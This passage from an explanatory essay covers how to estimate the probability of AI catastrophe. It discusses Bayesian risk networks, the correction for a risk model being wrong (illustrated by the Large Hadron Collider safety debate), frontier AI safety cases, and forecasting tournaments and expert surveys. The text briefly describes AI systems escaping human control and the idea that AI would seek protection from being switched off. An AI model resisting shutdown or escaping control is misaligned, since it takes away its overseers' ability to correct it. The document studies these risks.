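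A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram in which each box is an uncertain quantity, arrows run from causes to effects, and a table for each box gives its probabilities for every combination of its causes. Here an arrow would run from "good at hacking" to each of the two tasks. Evidence about one box also changes the probabilities for the others, so if investigators learn that the model has written working malicious software, the probability that the model can hide that software rises too.

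An earlier 2026 paper by Krystal Jackson and others proposed using such networks to decide when an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. Their networks include defences as well as attacks, so they can be used to estimate how much a safeguard lowers the risk. But a standard network can't contain loops, so it can't easily represent an attacker and a defender who keep reacting to each other. The tables also grow quickly. A box with ten yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to supply most of them.

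Jackson and colleagues brought 22 experts together to discuss the obstacles to models like these, and they regard correlation as one of the main ones. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, so five parameters make 10 pairs and ten make 45. Most current models assume that all the pairs are independent, which the workshop's report calls "rarely justified". But estimating the correlations doesn't always help, because those estimates are uncertain too and may add more error than they remove. This is a reason to use few parameters, and it applies to Carlsmith's chain as well. He makes each premise conditional on the ones before, so he doesn't have to estimate correlations separately, but he then has to judge how a world in which five unusual things have already happened would differ from ours.

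The participants also pointed out that most of the models describe a likely attack on defences that stay the same, whereas real defenders improve their systems and attackers change tactics, sometimes within a single attack. Modellers could include these reactions, but they would need many more parameters. They could instead keep the model simple and replace it often, but the field lacks the money and staff to do this.

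Each model also describes only a few of a vast number of scenarios, so its total may be a lower bound, like Carlsmith's. Such a model may still help a government judge which of two safeguards prevents more damage. It is much less useful to a company that wants to show its system is safe, because the company needs an upper bound, and a low total might only mean that the modellers left out the worst scenarios.

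The gaps are largest for the most serious risks. There is no equivalent of the MITRE catalogue for biological or chemical weapons, or for AI systems that escape human control. Loss of control also has no past cases from which to estimate a baseline. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control, but they have so far tested it mostly on cyber attacks. Forecasters therefore still have no tested model of this kind for the risk Carlsmith was trying to estimate.

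## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

A simulation can allow for doubt about the numbers in a risk model, but its result still depends on the model's structure being right. If Carlsmith's six premises misdescribe how AI systems could take power, better probabilities for each premise won't correct the answer. Doubt about the structure is called model uncertainty, and it matters most when a model gives a very low or very high probability.

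Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the arithmetic. Let X be a catastrophe, and let A be the claim that the argument behind an estimate is sound. A report that calculates the risk can give only P(X given A), because its calculation assumes that it contains no serious mistake. A reader wants P(X), which follows from the rule that ties conditional estimates to unconditional ones:

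P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The reader's probability is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report's figure were one in a trillion, or even zero, the reader's probability would still be about one in a million.

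The correction lowers high estimates in the same way. If a model gives 90%, and someone is 70% confident in the model and would say 5% if it were wrong, their probability is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 65%. In both directions the result moves towards P(X given not-A), so a figure that is already close to it hardly changes. If a model gives 5%, someone who is 80% confident in it and would otherwise say 10% ends up at 6%. The correction is modest for the many published estimates of AI risk in this middle region, but it matters far more for a claim that the risk is one in a million or 99%.

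*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies the same reasoning to the argument that superintelligent AI endangers humanity. The paper considers one way moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, might undermine that argument, and concludes that this possibility lowers the risk but not to zero. It adds that it is unclear how to assign a probability to a claim about the nature of morality, so even P(A) may be hard to state.

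The formula corrects a model's output. It shouldn't be applied automatically to a person's credence, which may already include their doubts about their arguments. Carlsmith, for example, would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that his premises miss. A reader who adds the same allowance to a credence that already includes it counts it twice.

### How scientific arguments fail

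Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and calculations. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers take a theory of gravity, use it to build a model of the asteroid and the bodies that pull on it, and then calculate the asteroid's path. The theory and the model don't have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's theory of gravity is good enough for most asteroids, although physicists have replaced it. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, then:

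P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

This assumes that calculation errors are equally likely whether or not the theory and model are adequate. If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model a 95% chance of being adequate, and the calculations a 98% chance of being correct, the argument has a 92% chance of being sound.

Ord and colleagues give historical examples of each kind of failure. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age. Physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity, so their theory lacked a source of heat. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft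 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

To estimate how often arguments fail, they first looked at retractions. Cokol and colleagues found in 2007 that journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

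These rates show that 1 in 1,000 is not an unreasonably high guess for P(not-A), but none of them measures it exactly. A rounding error, for example, seldom reverses a paper's conclusion. If not-A includes every error, it is common but usually harmless, so P(X given not-A) is very low. If it includes only errors that would overturn the conclusion, it is rarer, but P(X given not-A) is higher. Either definition works if the reader uses it for both probabilities. Combining the 11% from the first definition with a high P(X given not-A) from the second would greatly overestimate P(X).

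### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their argument to particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some critics feared that a collider might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that could convert everything it touched into more of the same. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, many at higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars.

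In 1999 Dar and colleagues used a version of this reply to put the strangelet risk from a new collider in New York below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument was 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, a paper about the same collider, had already described even a one-in-a-million probability of error as "alarmingly high" when trying to exclude a global catastrophe.

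In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the physicists' argument. The physicists had used the Earth's survival as evidence but ignored the observation selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with evidence about when planets formed. Their new limit, one in a trillion per year, was lower than the old one, so the physicists' conclusion still held.

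When the CERN laboratory near Geneva launched the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, there was a question of whether it could create dangerous black holes. Johnson (2017) describes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* how the case for the collider's safety kept changing. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that this one might, if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group then argued that any black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process nobody had observed. After a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned that theory in 2004, CERN commissioned a new analysis.

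Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published that analysis in 2008. Their first argument was that black holes would evaporate. Their second was that any that didn't would probably carry an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. Their third was that even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument matters only if the previous ones fail. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But a mistake in physics that all three rely on could defeat them together, in which case the second and third arguments would add much less assurance.

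Ord and colleagues still thought the report should not settle the question. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people, so P(X) would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X given not-A) would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for setting it that low. They stressed that these numbers were illustrative. Their conclusion depends mainly on the lack of an argument for a low P(X given not-A), and a physicist who finds the scenario far-fetched could reasonably put that probability much lower.

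The collider's years of running without incident don't settle the matter either. Johnson notes that, by Giddings and Mangano's analysis, a black hole in a world with one extra dimension might take 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

AI companies face a similar difficulty when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case meant to show that an AI system lacked the ability to help with cyber attacks. All seven components of the argument had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). They doubt that anyone could justify such confidence, especially in components that depend on future events, though they suggest that separate arguments for the same claim might help.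 Even with 95% confidence, a regulator would have to consider what might happen in the other 5% of cases.

### Mixing rival views

The two-case formula extends to any number of rival views of the world, each with its own weight. In *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger titotal imagines a woman called Harriet who is torn between three views.

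| View | Weight | Probability of catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly becomes unstoppable | 5% | Almost 100% | 5% |
| AI becomes powerful, but slowly enough for warnings | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Current AI is mostly hype | 25% | 1 in a trillion | Almost nothing |

Most of her 5.7% total comes from the view she finds least likely. Keeping the views separate also helps her update. News about poor security at biological laboratories might raise the 1% in the second row but would barely change the other two rows.

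A mixture of this kind can't fall below the contribution of any one view. If someone gives 10% weight to a view on which catastrophe has a probability of 60%, their total is at least 6%, even if every other view puts the probability at zero. To get the total below 1%, they have to cut that weight below 1.7%. Likewise, a pessimist who gives 10% weight to a view on which AI is harmless can't put the total risk above 90%.

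*x risk agnosticism* similarly argues that people who can't choose between ways of estimating existential risk should still take the risk seriously. They might start from the optimistic fact that humanity has never wiped itself out, or from the pessimistic idea that some barrier prevents most civilisations from spreading through space. An even split between a method that gives 0.1% and one that gives 10% yields about 5%, but the result depends on which methods they include.

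titotal objects to how much these totals can depend on very weak views. In the post's main example, a journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation and that its operators will switch it off. The cosmologist has no idea. When the journalist insists on numbers, he gives a 1% chance that the probability lies between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, another 1% that it lies between 10⁻⁹⁹ and 10⁻⁹⁸, and so on up to 1. His median is 10⁻⁵⁰. The journalist calculates the mean and reports that a renowned cosmologist puts the chance of shutdown at 1 in 230.

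The journalist's arithmetic is correct, for the same reason that the painting's owner had to insure it at the mean risk. The top slice, from 10% to 100%, supplies about nine-tenths of the total. titotal finds the result absurd because it makes a threat with no evidence behind it look thousands of times more likely than a giant asteroid strike, whose chance this century titotal puts at around one in a million. The asteroid estimate is lower because scientists have studied asteroids well enough to rule out a high risk. In the post's example, Charlie is 99% sure that worries about AI are baseless, but sees a 1% chance that a new data centre would kill everyone. From the same calculation, he could conclude that he should bomb it at the risk of a nuclear war, which titotal thinks would be crazy.

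Commenters on the post mostly blamed the cosmologist's numbers. Will Howard pointed out that the mean depends heavily on the lowest probability the cosmologist allowed. If his list had started at 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and given each factor of ten an equal share, the same calculation would have given about 1 in 2,300, even though he knew nothing more. harfe sided with the journalist and suspected that the cosmologist didn't really believe there was a 1% chance that the risk exceeded 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the headline should have said that an expert saw a 1% chance of living in a high-risk world. Readers might then have asked for research into whether that 1% was justified before spending anything on preventing a shutdown.

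These replies explain the absurd result without abandoning the method. They also suggest that someone making an estimate like Harriet's needs a reason for putting 5% on the worst view. Choosing 5% merely because it sounds cautious would repeat the cosmologist's mistake. Unlike the cosmologist, Harriet can examine real AI systems and detailed arguments, but people who have examined them still choose very different weights.

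### Where the other number comes from

The weak point in the formula is P(X given not-A). The model can't be used to estimate it, because it applies only if the model is wrong. Like the likelihood of the catch-all hypothesis, it has to cover every way of being wrong. A second model could estimate it, but that model might be wrong too. The table shows how much the overall probability depends on it when a report gives a probability of one in a billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

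| P(X given not-A) | P(X) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A critic can therefore say that the correction replaces a calculation with a guess. Crease (2016) goes further in *Unknown unknowns*, an article defending the collider, where he says it would be folly to act on "subjective" probabilities, which people derive from assumptions they can't check. He contrasts these with established probabilities, which rest on sound principles and records of actual events. If we acted on subjective probabilities, he argues, someone could invent a theory that poetry drives people to murder, give it a probability above zero, and use it to justify banning poets.

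Crease is right that a probability above zero doesn't justify a ban. But refusing to guess P(X given not-A) doesn't remove it from the calculation. Using the report's figure unchanged is correct only if P(A) is 1, or if the catastrophe is equally likely whether or not the argument is sound. The first requires an infallible report, and the second is also a guess about P(X given not-A). Ord and colleagues address cases like the poets by observing that when an action has no plausible way to cause a disaster, not acting seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that readers should ignore it and use the report's one in a billion, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right, the probability of catastrophe is still about one in 10 million.

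*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests basing the guess on the probability one had before seeing the argument. If an election model makes one candidate almost certain to win but the model is flawed, a person who knew nothing else should return towards 50%. A lottery ticket's one-in-a-billion chance of winning needs no such correction, because it was already the prior. This method works well when people agree on the prior, but for AI catastrophe the plausible reference classes gave priors from 0.1% to 83%.

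*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies the same formula to safety-critical systems such as aircraft, whose designers sometimes claim very low failure rates that turn out to be wrong. If assessors are 99% sure that a new aircraft has at most a 1 in a billion chance of a fatal failure per flight, and certain that the chance is no higher than 1 in 1,000, the lowest chance they can claim for the next flight is about 1 in 100,000. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much.

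A record of safe operation can then increase confidence. By their calculation, someone who is 80% sure of a 1 in 100,000 claim needs to see about 1,000 accident-free flights before trusting even a figure of 1 in 10,000. AI developers have less evidence to use, because they have few past safety claims to check and one system's safe operation is weak evidence that a much more capable successor will be safe.

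### One number, a range or neither

People who can't justify a value for P(X given not-A) may still have to act. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. It argues that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

One approach is to report a single averaged number as the best guess, as Harriet does. This always gives an answer and makes risks easy to compare, but it hides how much the number might change. Someone who saw only the painting owner's 6.8% couldn't tell how much inspecting the lock would change it, and a government that sees only "1%" can't tell whether research would be worth paying for.

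Another way is to give a range. Philosophers call this imprecise credence: a person's state of belief is a set of probabilities, and nothing in it singles out one of them. If P(X given not-A) could be anything from 0 to 1, the one-in-a-billion report implies a range from about one in a billion to 1 in 1,000, and the model that says 90% implies a range from 63% to 93%. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derive the upper end for an engineer who has a doubt x about a claim that the failure probability is below y. The worst case is certain failure if the claim is false, which gives:

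(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

If a risk is claimed to be 1 in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the claim is wrong, the risk could be as high as about 1.1%. An engineer who wants that upper limit to be below 1 in 1,000 must therefore have less than 1 in 1,000 doubt about the claim, however low the claimed risk is.

The range reflects what the model leaves out, but it may not help anyone decide. If banning a technology is the better choice at one end of the range and using it is better at the other, decision-makers need a further rule to choose between them. Evidence may not narrow the range much either. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 widens a range of 0.1% to 50% to about 1% to 91%, and a range that includes every probability between 0 and 1 never narrows.

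Adam Elga argued in 2010 that using ranges can also lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone's credence that a bill will pass runs from 10% to 80%. One bet pays $15 if the bill passes and loses $10 if it fails. A second pays $15 if the bill fails and loses $10 if it passes. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But the first bet looks bad at 10% and the second looks bad at 80%, so if people may refuse any bet that looks bad somewhere in their range, they may refuse both. Defenders of ranges can add a rule that requires people to consider the bets together, but this complicates the theory.

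It is also possible to decide without any probabilities. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) discusses "deep uncertainty", where there isn't enough information even to begin a forecast, and notes that specialists in the subject think people can still make reasonable decisions. The simplest rule, maximin, picks the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret picks the option that limits how much worse off people could be than if they had chosen correctly. Suppose a company must decide whether to release an AI system now or test it for another year, with these losses in billions of dollars:

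| | System is safe | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 1,000 |
| Test first | 10 | 20 |

Testing is the better choice under both rules. Its worst loss is $20 billion, compared with $1,000 billion for releasing the system, and its greatest regret is $10 billion, compared with $980 billion. But testing has the lower average loss only if the chance of danger is above about 1%. If the chance were one in a million, releasing the system would cost $1 million on average, yet a company following either rule would spend $10 billion on testing.

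The rules' results also depend on which futures are listed. If someone adds a future in which the system would have stopped a pandemic, with a loss of 0 for releasing it and 2,000 for testing it first, release becomes the better choice under both rules. Excluding this future as too far-fetched requires a judgement about probability, which the rules were supposed to avoid.

Johnson wants courts to judge experiments like the collider without relying on calculated probabilities. He suggests that judges ask who made the safety assessment, whether their careers depend on the result, and how many disputable steps the argument takes. These are good questions about P(A), and a judge can answer them without a physics degree, but the answers don't establish how much doubt is too much. Johnson himself describes how avoiding numbers can help the people running an experiment. In 2007, CERN's chief scientific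 officer told a reporter that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero instead of very small. This spared them from saying how large a risk of destroying the Earth would be acceptable.

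## Asking people for small probabilities and combining their answers

Any probability estimate for an AI catastrophe relies on somebody's judgement about the prior, the steps of a model or the chance that the model is wrong. Researchers have therefore asked experts, skilled forecasters and the public for estimates. The answers depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is phrased. When panel members' answers differ by factors of thousands, the combined estimate also depends on the method of averaging.

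### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied many of the figures quoted so far, ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or catastrophic risk in general. They first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams, so that each side had to answer the other's arguments. Finally, each team read a summary of another team's reasoning before its members settled on their forecasts.

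The organisers paid participants for accurate forecasts and gave prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Waiting until 2100 to pay participants was impractical, so for questions about years after 2030 the organisers rewarded them for predicting one another's answers.

The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, but answers within each group differed far more than the two medians did. Seven people answered exactly zero. Among the other experts and superforecasters, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. The tournament's narrow confidence intervals around the medians show only how precisely the sample estimates each group's median. They can stay narrow even if some members are sure that AI will cause extinction and others are sure it won't, as long as enough answers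 lie close to the median.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed about more than AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear risks, so the disagreement may come partly from different general views of how fragile the world is.

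Karger and colleagues report that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of argument, even though both had an incentive to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians would, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already thought. Since the two sides started from different priors, their failure to converge doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. But each side also learned that well-informed people had heard its arguments and rejected them, and most participants seem to have given this evidence little weight.

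Some participants blamed the tournament's format. Teammates, most of them anonymous, debated in written comment threads, and feedback on a forecast could take more than a week. One superforecaster complained that teams had to spread their attention over 59 questions, even though a few, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability, accounted for most of the disagreement. Live conversation and fewer questions might have changed people's forecasts more, though nobody has shown that they would.

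### A later panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them for the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

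| Assumed progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put the probability of a catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 12%, without assuming any particular rate of AI progress. The new panel's figure is lower even if progress is rapid, although AI advanced a great deal between the two estimates. The new panel includes a wider range of specialists, some of them non-technical, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

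The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters gave this a 70% chance, the experts 62% and the public 35%. So superforecasters aren't simply more optimistic about AI than experts are. Their doubts in 2022 were partly about whether anything could kill nearly everyone, and several teams in the tournament stressed how hard it would be to reach remote islands and isolated tribes.

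### Percentages and "1 in X"

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 American college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same group, the organisers first showed respondents ten events with their probabilities, including tails on a fair coin (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked respondents to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

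The first of these answers is 750,000 times lower than 5%. No news about the world could have justified such a change between the surveys, so at least one of the two medians, and perhaps both, is a poor measure of what these people believed. Many of them may have had only a vague sense that extinction was unlikely, which could suggest a small whole number when the question asks for a percentage and odds of one in many millions when it includes comparisons with lightning and presidents.

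The experiment can't show which change mattered, because the organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time. To separate the two effects, they would need all four combinations:

| | No examples, or only common events | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | Median 5% | Not tested |
| "1 in X" | Not tested | Median 1 in 15 million |

A reader of the institute's announcement proposed a way to test whether the answer format or the accompanying examples affect people's estimates. Suppose researchers listed lightning deaths as 0.0003%. If people still answered 5%, the format would be responsible, but if their answers fell to a millionth of a percent, the examples would be responsible. For the missing "1 in X" version, the reader suggested examples such as rolling a five on a die.

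Nobody knows how strongly the effect applies to experts. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected it to be weaker for experts, most of whom already had considered views, and for superforecasters, who are used to converting odds into percentages. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. If asking for answers as "1 in X" lowered the AI experts' estimates by a factor of a thousand, their median would be about 1 in 33,000 instead of 3%.

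The tournament's background material on AI risk also gave participants seven earlier estimates: four of 5%, one of 10%, one of 0.05% and one range from zero to 10%. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others treated the best-known estimates as the most pessimistic answer they could respectably give. The list may have moved forecasts towards 5%, but it can't explain the whole gap between the groups, since the superforecasters saw the same list and gave 0.38%.

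### The pull towards equal shares

The categories in a question can also influence the answer. Psychologists call this partition dependence. People start from an equal share for each category and then adjust too little. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to divide the cases in which a car won't start among a list of causes. With the full list, people gave about 8% to "all other problems". The researchers then removed several causes, which should have raised that share to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Professional mechanics made a similar mistake.

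A simple formula shows how this could affect estimates of AI risk. Let b be the probability someone would give a category after careful thought, n the number of categories and w the weight of the equal share:

stated probability = w × 1/n + (1 − w) × b

Suppose a person's considered probability of an AI catastrophe is 1%, and w is 20%.

| Categories offered | Stated probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
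| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 10.8% |
| Catastrophe and four milder outcomes | 4.8% |
| Four kinds of catastrophe, no catastrophe | 16.8% in total |

The person's considered belief is the same in every row. The effect is worst for small probabilities, because an equal share is then far above the considered belief. If the considered belief were 40%, the answer to the yes-or-no question would be 42%.

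It is hard to tell how much partition dependence affects AI researchers. In a 2022 survey, they divided 100% among five outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the median for the worst was 5%. Researchers in the same series of surveys have also given a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment when asked about that outcome alone. The five-outcome question assumes that human-level AI exists, so it should produce the higher figure. Partition dependence could have cancelled the difference by raising answers to the yes-or-no question more, but a tendency to choose 5% as an answer could also explain the match. Survey designers could measure the effect by randomly giving respondents different lists of outcomes and comparing the total probability assigned to the same outcomes.

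### Who answers

The surveys of AI researchers are much larger than the tournament. Katja Grace, who leads them, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,321 received the general version of the question about extinction or severe disempowerment. Their mean answer was 16.2%, far above the median of 5%, because a minority gave very high figures.

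About 15% of the researchers Grace and her colleagues contacted took part. Half of those who answered gave a probability of 5% or more, which is about 7.5% of everyone contacted if the same proportion holds across the survey. The share of all the contacted researchers who put the risk that high could be anywhere from under one in ten, if all the others would have answered below 5%, to over nine in ten, if they all would have answered 5% or more. Neither extreme is likely, but even surveying 20,000 people wouldn't rule them out if the response rate stayed the same.

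People worried about AI may be more willing to answer questions about its future. But people who think AI is very dangerous may have avoided careers in building it, which would bias the answers the other way. The tournament had a similar problem. Among its experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has promoted work on AI risk for years. The experts' median estimate of 3% may therefore be higher than that of AI specialists in general.

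In 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree about AI risk. He found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The least worried respondents also knew the least about such ideas. This might mean that the arguments persuade people who study them, or equally that people study them because they are already worried. Field questioned everyone only once, so his survey can't show which explanation is right.

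*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him in a conversation. The survey used the researchers' question but added an assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

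Most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 moved up and six moved down. Among 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two moved down and none moved up, which is too few to show a trend. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. This compares the observed split between rises and falls with an even split, so it is evidence that the audience became more worried, but not evidence about whether the increased worry was justified.

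The figures are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. People who go to a talk with that title are probably already interested in AI risk, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. The assumption that companies would be unimpeded also makes catastrophe more likely. Respondents had to pick one of seven ranges, only one of which was below 5%, so someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to choose the same range as someone who thought it was 4%.

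The next table compares the medians. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports another figure for the American public from one of its earlier surveys.

| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| US public, Rethink Priorities | Extinction from AI by 2100 | About 15% |
| College graduates, percentages | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 1 in 30 million |
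| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| 59 people at a 2026 summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% |
| Harvard audience before the talk | As for AI researchers, with companies largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

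The median answer in Rethink Priorities' survey was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. The largest of the three figures for the public is 4.5 million times the smallest, a far wider gap than the one between the specialist groups' medians. A headline such as "the public sees a 15% chance of extinction" may therefore reflect the questionnaire's design more than what the public believes.

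### Weighting experts by test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for combining experts' estimates that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The panel's organiser first collects questions from the experts' field whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possibilities into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

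The organiser then counts how often the truth fell into each range. If s₁ to s₄ are the observed shares and p₁ to p₄ the expected ones, the mismatch is their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum over the four ranges of sᵢ × ln( sᵢ / pᵢ )

With N test questions, the organiser compares 2 × N × D with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives the expert's calibration score, which is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

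Suppose Ann and Ben each answer ten questions.

| | Truths in the four ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 |
| Ben | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

Ben was far too confident. He expected nine of the ten true values to fall within his ranges, but only four did. Cooke also rewards experts for giving narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the true value with a very wide one, such as zero to a billion. The organiser multiplies each expert's calibration score by a measure of how informative their ranges are. Even if Ben's ranges are twice as informative as Ann's, she gets more than 99% of the weight. Organisers often set a minimum calibration score, which would exclude Ben altogether.

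The method suits quantities like those in models of cyber attacks, such as how many groups attack a certain kind of target each year. It is harder to apply to extinction. An organiser can test AI experts on next year's benchmark scores, but someone who predicts those well may have no special insight into whether humanity could stop a hostile AI. Test questions about ordinary quantities also reveal little about how well someone estimates probabilities as small as one in a thousand. Performance weights wouldn't have resolved the tournament's main disagreement, which was between superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 short-range questions resolved by mid-2025.

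### Discussing the evidence without seeking agreement

Another way to improve a panel is to organise its discussion. The IDEA protocol does this in four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and answers privately, giving the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. Asking for the extremes first is meant to stop people from fixing on one number and drawing a narrow range around it. When the question is about a quantity, experts also say how confident they are that their range contains the true value.

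A facilitator then shows everyone the answers without names, and the group discusses why they differ. The experts share evidence and clear up misunderstandings about the question, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then privately gives a second answer, and the facilitator combines these, usually by taking the mean. Keeping individual answers private in both rounds makes it harder for a senior or talkative person to sway the group. Saeri and colleagues used a related procedure, a Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's.

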